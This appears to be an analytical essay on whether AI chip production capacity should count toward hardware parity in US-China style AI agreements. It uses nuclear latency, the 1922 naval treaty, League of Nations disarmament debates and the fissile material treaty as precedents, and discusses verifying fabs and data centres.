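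How well latency deters an attack is much less clear. In a December 2024 talk, *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) cited President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites as evidence that Iran's closeness to a bomb had some deterrent effect. Six months later, Israel and the United States bombed those sites. Iran's closeness to a bomb may have made Biden cautious, but it also gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack before Iran got any closer. Attacking a country that already has a bomb carries a different risk, because that country may be able to hit back with it.

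Ford, a former US arms control official, doubts that treaties or international organisations can control latency, because it is a matter of degree and almost any advanced country has some. Other governments worry about Iran's centrifuges but hardly at all about Germany's share in a European enrichment company, so a rule based only on capacity would treat very different countries alike. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reaches a similar conclusion from the case of Japan, which has long been able to make bomb material but has not built a bomb. It recommends judging a country's intentions as well as its equipment.

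A new government can reverse a country's policy on nuclear weapons in a day, but building an enrichment plant takes years. This is a good reason to limit capacity even in countries that seem to have no plans to build weapons, though it also gives those countries a reason to refuse limits.

Ford also describes an early proposal to use production capacity as a safeguard. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which American officials wrote in 1946, proposed placing nuclear plants in many countries under an international authority. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs to avoid falling behind. Ford thinks such a balance would probably be unstable in a world without nuclear weapons. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control.

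### Ships without shipyards: the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building large numbers of battleships, at great expense. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed with France and Italy in February 1922, stopped this arms race by limiting capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of them once old ships had been replaced. Japan could have 315,000 tons, or 60% as much, and France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty set separate limits for aircraft carriers.

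The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of shipyards, gun factories or steelworks, but a few of its provisions restricted latent capacity. Its members could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening the decks to carry guns of up to six inches. They also agreed not to build new naval bases, or expand repair facilities, in much of the Pacific.

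Ships under construction were hard to classify because they fell between finished weapons and idle capacity. The Americans wanted to count an unfinished ship in proportion to the work already done on it, which raised their own total. The Japanese insisted that the battleship *Mutsu* was complete and that they should keep it. They kept it, but in exchange the Americans finished two more battleships and the British built two new ones.

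The two leading admirals in the Japanese delegation drew opposite conclusions from American shipbuilding capacity, as the historian Sadao Asada recounts in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō accepted the 60% ratio because Japan could never win a building race against the United States, so it would benefit from a treaty that limited American building. His chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, thought Japan needed a higher ratio because the Americans could expand their fleet quickly in a war, while Japan would have to fight mostly with the ships it already had.

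The treaty worked well for the ships it covered. The three largest navies started no new battleships for more than a decade, apart from the two British ones. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Another treaty in 1930 limited those navies' total cruiser tonnage. In the 1930s Japan also built naval support ships that its yards could later convert into aircraft carriers.

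The limits indirectly affected shipyards and armour makers, which need orders to survive. British capacity shrank so much during the pause that when Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Limiting a stock of weapons can therefore also reduce the capacity to produce them, but the countries had not agreed how much capacity each should lose.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. After that, the naval balance depended on how many ships each country could build. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships, more than two and a half times the total tonnage of capital ships the treaty had allowed the United States. Japan's naval staff expected its fleet to fall from about 70% of the American one in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. This gave Japan's leaders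 a reason to fight soon, if they were going to fight at all, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The United States then commissioned 17 large Essex-class aircraft carriers before the war ended, while Japan could complete only a handful of comparable ships.

The agreed ratio of ships lasted only as long as the treaty did, and American industry could replace it with a far more lopsided one within a few years. Still, it would be unfair to blame the war on the treaty's failure to limit shipyards. Japan was already fighting in China, and the American oil embargo of 1941 put it under more immediate pressure. The United States also would not have agreed to limit its steelworks in 1922.

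### The League of Nations and "war potential"

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, had a duty to draw up plans for general disarmament. Its Covenant committed members to share information about their armed forces and about industries "adaptable to war-like purposes", but not to limit those industries.

In December 1925 the Council of the League of Nations set up a commission to prepare a disarmament conference and gave it a list of questions, beginning with what "armaments" meant. Another was whether a treaty could limit a country's ultimate strength in war, or only its strength in peacetime. The Council also asked how to set each country's allowance, considering, among other factors, how long the country would take to turn peacetime armaments into wartime ones. This is much the same idea as conversion time for AI chips.

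France wanted to count what it called *potentiel de guerre*, or war potential, which included population, industry and raw materials. The Treaty of Versailles had reduced the German army to 100,000 men, but Germany still had about 50% more people than France and much more heavy industry. If France cut its army to the German level, the two armies would be the same size, but Germany would be far stronger after a year or two of war. The French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, argued that a country with less potential should therefore be allowed more soldiers and weapons in peacetime.

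Britain thought a treaty should cover only peacetime forces. Its delegate, Robert Cecil, objected that war potential was too vague to measure and impossible to limit. No government would close its steelworks or chemical plants, and any country could use a rival's factories as an excuse for a larger army. Britain also had a lot of industry and a small army, so the French method would have worked against it.

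The French idea amounts to a sum:

counted strength = armed forces in service + w × war potential

The weight, w, sets how much potential counts relative to forces in service. If w is zero, the sum counts only forces in service, which was the British position. A large w would have justified a French army several times the size of Germany's. The commission had no way to choose a value that both sides would accept, because nobody could say how many steelworks were worth one division.

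France refused to count another kind of potential, its trained reservists. Its conscription system trained a new group of young men every year and then sent them home, but they could be called up in a war. Britain, which had no peacetime conscription, wanted to count them. Each country wanted to count the kind of potential that the other had more of. Britain gave way in 1928 as part of a bargain over limits on warships.

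The commission's military experts concluded that a treaty could limit only peacetime forces. Its 1930 draft treaty therefore left out industry and trained reservists. It did discourage governments from having civil aircraft built with military features, because airliners seemed easy to turn into bombers. The draft also left blank the numbers of troops and weapons that each country could have, and when the disarmament conference met in 1932, its members could not agree on them. Germany withdrew in October 1933, and the conference produced no treaty.

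The dispute over war potential was only one cause of the failure. France also wanted a firm promise of help if Germany attacked, which Britain would not give, and Hitler came to power a year after the conference opened. But Germany did rearm quickly, as the French had most feared. It had an army of about 100,000 when Hitler took office, and less than seven years later it invaded Poland with about 1.5 million men.

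The Treaty of Versailles tried to limit Germany's production capacity. It allowed arms manufacture only in factories that the Allies approved, and required the rest to close. German companies got around this by designing submarines at an office in the Netherlands, and the German army tested tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. The limit on factories at home could not stop German engineers from staying in practice abroad, and it became difficult to enforce after Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927.

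### Production without stocks: the fissile material treaty

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would be the reverse of the Washington treaty, since it would shut down or inspect the factories and, in its simplest form, leave existing stocks alone.

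Countries disagreed about those stocks from the start. In March 1995 Gerald Shannon, the Canadian diplomat assigned to find terms on which talks could begin, reported a compromise that postponed the dispute. The talks would be about banning production, but any country could raise the question of existing stocks once they had started.

A ban on producing bomb material favours whichever country has the larger stock when the ban takes effect. Suppose one country has enough material for 100 bombs and its rival has enough for 40, and each makes enough for five more every year. If production continues for ten years, they will have enough for 150 and 90, and the ratio between their stocks will have fallen from 2.5 to about 1.7. If a treaty stops production today, the ratio will stay at 2.5.

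Pakistan argues that India has more fissile material, including plutonium from civilian reactors that it could use in weapons, and that a ban covering only new production would make the imbalance permanent. Pakistan's objections grew stronger after 2008, when the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their usual rules. India could then import uranium for its power reactors and save its own for bombs.

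The United States, Britain, France and Russia would rather limit the treaty to new production. They have all stopped making fissile material for weapons and have more than enough left from the Cold War, so a ban would affect them very little. India also opposes covering existing stocks.

The talks are supposed to take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so any one country can block them. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and achieved nothing. In May 2009 the conference agreed on a programme that included negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked them from starting. Three decades after Shannon's report, there is still no treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have kept producing material.

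Even if everyone agreed to include existing stocks, inspectors would find them harder to check than production. An operating enrichment or plutonium plant is large, and inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out. A stock is the result of decades of production, much of it under wartime secrecy and with poor records. In 2012 the US Department of Energy published a full account of American plutonium since 1944, in which the records and the physical inventory differed by 2.4 tonnes. That is enough for about 300 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb. Most of the difference was probably measurement error and material stuck in pipes or lost in waste, but a foreign inspector could not easily tell that from a hidden reserve.

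## Should production capacity count toward parity?

Two rivals that wanted equal AI hardware could define "equal" in at least three ways:

- Under a stock rule, each side may have the same computing power in service. Factories don't count.
- Under a window rule, each side adds to its installed chips whatever its factories could put into service before the other side could respond. The two totals must match.
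- Under a two-cap rule, one limit covers installed chips and a separate limit covers yearly production capacity.

These rules give very different results for the imaginary countries Northland and Southland. Each has 1 million H100-equivalents in service, but Northland can make 1 million more a year and Southland only 100,000. Under a stock rule, they are equal. Under a two-cap rule that held both to Southland's level, Northland would have to give up 90% of its production capacity.

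### How the answer changes with the response window

The window rule depends on the response window, the time between a rival's first move to build up and the moment the other side's answer takes effect:

counted strength = chips in service + yearly production × response window in years

With a one-year window, Northland has 20 units and Southland 11. To make the totals equal, Northland could cut its production to 1 unit a year, or the agreement could let Southland start with 19 units. As a compromise, Northland could cut production to 4 units a year and Southland could start with 13, giving each a total of 14.

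| Response window | Northland's total | Southland's total | Northland's lead | Starting stock Southland would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | None | 10 |
| 3 months | 12.5 | 10.25 | 22% | 12.25 |
| 6 months | 15 | 10.5 | 43% | 14.5 |
| 1 year | 20 | 11 | 82% | 19 |
| 2 years | 30 | 12 | 150% | 28 |

At the League of Nations, France and Britain never agreed on how much weight to give industry when counting armed strength. The weight is easier to set for AI chips because factory output and the existing stock are measured in the same unit. Annual output can be multiplied by the number of years the comparison covers, then added to the stock.

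The window has to be long enough for a country to notice its rival's build-up, decide how to respond and carry out the response. Suppose Southland took two months to notice and one month to decide, then needed 11 months to make and install extra chips, as Huawei might. Its window would be 14 months. If it had to build a factory first, the window would be several years, so the country with less capacity has more reason to worry about its rival's capacity. But if Southland could respond with sanctions, or by restarting AI work it had paused, a few months might be enough. Negotiators would certainly argue about the number, but they could estimate it.

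Giving the weaker producer a larger stock has a serious drawback, because it would leave each country vulnerable at a different time. If Southland starts with 19 units, it is far ahead for most of the first year, with 19.5 units to Northland's 15 at six months. The two are equal for a moment at the end of that year, and after two years Northland leads by 30 to 21. Only equal stocks and equal production keep the countries level throughout, which is the main advantage of the two-cap rule.

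A production cap also has to specify whether it limits what factories make or what they could make. If Northland promised to make only 1 unit a year but kept all its factories, it would have 9 units a year of idle capacity. Restarting the idle production lines would add less than 1 unit within a year if the restart took 11 months, or 4.5 units if it took six. Limiting output therefore removes much of the danger over a short period, but over two years the idle lines could add 10 to 13 units.

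The United States and China are less evenly matched than Northland and Southland. Suppose they agreed on 20 million H100-equivalents each and ignored production. At 2026 rates, American buyers would add about 26 million in the next year and Chinese factories about 1.1 million, bringing the totals to about 46 million and 21 million. If the United States got credit only for chips made entirely on its own soil, it would add almost nothing and China would be slightly ahead. The two governments would have to settle who gets credit for factories in Taiwan and South Korea before the window mattered much.

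### The commitment problem

A stock rule would be enough if Northland could convincingly promise never to use its extra capacity. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explained why such promises are hard to believe. War is costly, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength to a fight with the same likely result. But nobody can force a government to keep to the settlement once it has become stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon argues that this problem, rather than a rival's growth in itself, can lead rational states into preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a rival from getting stronger.

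Suppose Northland and Southland divide something valuable in proportion to their computing power, and each would lose 10% of the total value if they fought. Today each has 10 units of computing power and gets half. Northland can make 10 more units a year, and Southland can make 1. If Southland fights now, it can expect about 40%. If it waits a year, Northland will have 20 units to its 11 and Southland's share will fall to 35%, so fighting now looks better. Northland would gladly promise Southland 45% forever to avoid the fight, but in a year it would have a strong incentive to demand more for itself. If Northland could make only 4 units a year, Southland's share after a year would be 44%, and waiting would be better than fighting.

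The example shows why the speed of the change matters, although real power doesn't follow chip counts so closely. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell concluded that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, and he found this same mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A government in Southland's position could also do something less drastic, such as sabotage a factory or refuse to sign the agreement.

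The political scientists Debs and Monteiro add a qualification, summarised in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. If a government can see its rival's military investments before they take effect, it can deter them by threatening to respond. On this view, the dangerous build-ups are the hidden or ambiguous ones. This is a good reason to inspect chip factories even without limiting them. But visibility only helps if the weaker side can make a strong enough threat. Japan could see the American naval programme of 1940, which Congress had passed openly, but had no way to deter it.

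Problems may also arise even if both countries keep their promises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have many more chips, even though its AI had not improved. The leader would therefore have to pay for closer monitoring. In the paper's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

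In this model, a production cap that allowed only replacements would stop the catch-up time from shrinking. This is a strong argument for limiting production in any long pause. The model's dates mean little, however, because Gan had to assume what each government would gain and lose, and also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, which is faster than its measured growth.

Gan's results also suggest that hardware parity could make a pause harder to keep. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

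### Would new chips arrive in time to matter?

A factory can't train a model, so a short race depends mostly on chips already in service. How short it has to be can be calculated. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year and all the chips stay busy, the chips in service at the start of a race lasting R years do this share of the total work:

share = R × ln g ÷ (g^R − 1)

At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the shares are:

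| Length of the race | Work done by chips in service at the start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 18 months | 45% |
| 3 years | 17% |

Counting only installed chips is a reasonable approximation for a race of a few months. In the scenario Gan uses, which comes from the AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. New chips would do more than half the computing in a race that long. The window rule accounts for the length of the race by giving production little weight when the window is short.

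### Counting the same chip twice

Under the window rule, each chip appears only once in any single count, though the same chip can count as future production in one count and as stock in a later one. Northland's total of 20 is a forecast of what it could have in a year.

But the forecast rises as the factories deliver chips. Suppose the agreement sets a ceiling of 20 units with a one-year window, so Northland starts at the limit. When its factories have delivered one more unit, its total is 11 in service plus 10 a year, or 21, and it has to close some capacity to stay within the ceiling. If it keeps adjusting this way, after a year it will have about 16 units in service and capacity for just under 4 a year. Eventually it could make only enough to replace worn-out chips. If a tenth wore out each year, it would end up with about 18 units in service and production of 1.8 a year.

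Meanwhile, Southland, with a total of 11, could build factories or buy chips until it reached the ceiling too. The two countries would gradually become more alike, but Northland would have to keep closing factories it had paid for, and its government would have to explain the closures to the factories' owners.

### Civilian factories and secret yields

AI chips use only a small part of the world's advanced logic wafers, so a cap on those wafers would mostly affect phones and computers. A cap on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or CoWoS packaging would target AI chips much more precisely, because they use most of both. Every chip with HBM also needs CoWoS packaging, so either cap could limit the total number of these chips.

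An HBM cap is weak because designers can build AI chips without HBM, as Huawei did with the Ascend 950PR. Limiting only HBM would encourage more such chips, so an agreement would probably need to cover packaging, or finished AI chips of every kind.

Banks, hospitals and laboratories also use AI chips, so any limit on AI hardware harms civilian users. This objection applies to a cap on installed chips as much as to a cap on factories.

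Secret yields are a bigger problem. If outsiders could misjudge Northland's yield by a fifth in either direction, its production might be anywhere from 8 to 12 units a year. With a three-month window, its total would be between 12 and 13, which is probably precise enough. With a one-year window it would be between 18 and 22, and with a two-year window it would be between 26 and 34.

Inspectors could avoid most of this problem by counting finished chips as they leave the packaging plant. Faulty dies never get that far, so the inspectors would not need to know the yield for this count. They would still need it to estimate what idle lines could produce. Companies would resist disclosing it, because a rival could learn a lot from an accurate figure. Gan cites a broader argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance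 can threaten a country's security.

### Schelling and the rush to rearm

Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) considers what might happen if every country gave up its nuclear weapons but some could rebuild them. A Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title (2009) quotes the central passage. Schelling expected the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen others to have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding their weapons, and to have chosen one another's nuclear facilities as targets. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, because whoever built the first few weapons could coerce the others.

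Idle chip factories could cause a similar rush. If an agreement held Northland to a tenth of its capacity, Southland would have to treat every crisis as the possible start of full production. It might also be tempted to bomb the factories first. Advanced fabs and memory plants are few, easy to find and slow to replace, so a successful attack could set Northland back for years.

But this is mainly an argument against leaving factories idle. An agreement that left out capacity, or limited only output, would leave those factories in place. A limit on capacity would require Northland to dismantle them or convert them in a way that is slow to reverse.

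Schelling's argument also depends on how powerful the first few weapons are. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply on an arms control website, observed that the argument rests on the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons and their irresistible appeal in a crisis. A country that reopened a factory and made its first thousand AI chips would not gain that kind of power over a country with a million.

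Production capacity matters more when each side keeps fewer chips. Ford suggests that a country's ability to build a bomb probably seemed less destabilising when the two superpowers had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them. As they disarmed, that ability mattered more. If Northland and Southland each had 100 units of chips instead of 10, a year of full production would change the balance to 110 to 101, a lead of only 9%. If they started with none, it would be 10 to 1. Schelling's fear is therefore most relevant to a plan to abolish AI chips, and the lower the limit on installed chips, the more important it is to limit production too.

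### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four new institutions, calls the comparison between AI training and uranium enrichment "highly suggestive". Both need scarce, expensive equipment that can serve peaceful or military purposes. But breakout time, which the Iran negotiators used to combine stock and capacity, is the time needed to reach a threshold, such as enough uranium for one bomb. AI chips have no similar threshold, because a country with half as many chips can still do half as much work.

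AI may have thresholds of its own, even if computing power doesn't. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people, which they think would probably kill everyone. All four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a cautious limit slightly below what the leading models of 2025 needed.

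They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach this limit. At the same efficiency, a million would take 17 minutes. Real training jobs don't scale that perfectly to a million chips, but either the United States or China could clearly exceed the limit with a small part of the chips it already has. Production capacity is almost irrelevant to a threshold that low, but it matters in a longer competition where each side keeps trying to build something better than the other has.

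The computing needed to reach any dangerous level of ability would also fall over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Two countries could keep their hardware equal while both got closer to a system that neither could control, because parity limits one side's advantage over the other rather than the ability of the AI they build.

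Another difference is that AI chips earn money in peacetime. A country gives up no income by agreeing not to build more bombs, but a cap on making chips costs more as demand grows. A company can also switch its chips to military work just by loading new software, while reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb.

AI chips also lose value faster than uranium-235, which keeps almost all of its value in storage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* stresses that the best AI chips are hard to stockpile, which is true as long as better ones keep coming. Under a strict production cap, old chips would stay useful for longer because few new ones would replace them. Barnett is therefore right to worry that governments might hoard chips before an agreement takes effect, much as Chinese buyers hoarded HBM before the US controls of December 2024.

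### What proposed AI agreements say about production

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit both installed chips and chip production, though their aim is to stop superintelligence rather than to balance two rivals. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each member would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Each member would also have to give an international technical body a register of these chips and update it every 90 days.

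Inspectors would follow new chips from the logic and memory fabs through packaging and testing until they reached a declared facility. Any production that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop. The treaty would also let its governing council limit the world's yearly output of AI chips, to prevent members from building up so much capacity that one could leave and break out quickly. The limit would allow replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications".

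This last power is close to a two-cap rule, but it has two weaknesses as a guarantee of parity. First, it limits factories' production, while the stated danger is their capacity, so members might keep idle lines. Second, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, who must agree on every such decision, so the country with more factories could block a limit.

Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to each other, but they would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. They especially worry that a country could join, build a supply chain and then leave. The restriction is sensible, but it would preserve the advantage of whoever had the best factories at the start. China, which can't yet make its own advanced lithography machines, could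 object much as Pakistan does to a ban on producing bomb material.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting members keep their chips and factories makes breakout faster. They write that if members dismantled both, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version because it keeps the benefits of existing AI and seems politically easier.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that six would track chip production but only two would cap it. Those two are MIRI's draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which combines production caps with export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* lists no method in the latter for finding hidden data centres.

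Another approach limits only the computing power in use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security devices attached to AI chips, suggests capping the total computing power in data centres, because limits on individual training runs leave a loophole. A country with more chips could use them to run AI systems that research better algorithms, then use those algorithms to build better research systems within the same limits. This is a good argument for capping installed computing power, but a country with large chip factories could exceed the cap soon after leaving the agreement.

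Production capacity also affects which countries need to sign an agreement. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes talks among the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories. That would include South Korea and, more awkwardly, Taiwan. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

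### Can inspectors see factories better than chips?

Most people who have studied the question think new chips are easier to track than old ones. Shavit argued this early, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide could then make chips at 14 nanometres or below. He proposed continuous video monitoring of their most important machines and a directory of who owned each chip. Packaging took place at more sites, so somebody would have to sign for the wafers and dies at each step, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing.

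Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They counted fewer than 20 facilities making the most advanced AI chips, compared with millions of chips already in use that nobody had tracked from the start. Barnett also judges that tracking new production is "considerably easier" than finding chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

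The comparison looks different for an outsider who can't enter the buildings:

| What inspectors want to measure | How easily they could find it | What they would still need to learn inside |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic fabs | Very easily | How many wafers are for AI chips, and the yield |
| Memory plants | Easily | How much of the memory becomes HBM, and the yield |
| Packaging plants | Fairly easily | How many finished AI chips leave |
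| Data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Usually, from satellite images | What chips it has and what they do |
| Data centre with 1,000 | With difficulty, since its cooling resembles a hospital's | The same |
| Container with 100 | Hardly at all | The same |

Factories are easy to find, but their output is hard to measure from outside, as the conflicting estimates for SMIC show. Memory plants are probably the hardest to judge, because a plant that makes ordinary memory may also make the dies for HBM. Inspectors would need to see the machines that drill and stack the dies, and to count the finished stacks.

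Installed chips have the opposite problem. They are hard to find, but once inspectors find them, counting them and looking up their rated performance is simple. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, it found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. They warn that their 10,000 figure comes from this single analysis. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

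A country could hide many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of about 20 million chips worldwide, on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. If the unaccounted-for chips were H100-equivalents and all belonged to China, they would equal a quarter of its projected stock at the end of 2026, or slightly more than Huawei's output that year.

Monitoring the chips that each side declares is easier. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA has, could check random samples from 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. They would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to total computing power, so checking the roughly 55 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026 would take about 430, and they would not find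 chips that a country had failed to declare.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden chips as a separate task from checking declared ones. It describes six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical and come from security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The technical methods still need a lot of development. The others are available now but depend on how many people know the secret and whether they will talk.

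Production monitoring makes the search for hidden chips easier over time. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, nobody can add to the hidden stock, and the chips already in it gradually fail. If 10% failed each year, fewer than half would still work after seven years. An undetected production line would add chips to the hidden stock every year, so inspectors would have to monitor factories for as long as the agreement lasted.

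Governments have accepted factory monitoring before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray it, without entering the factory. Inspectors at a chip packaging plant would have to do more than watch the gate, because someone could carry an AI chip out in a coat pocket.
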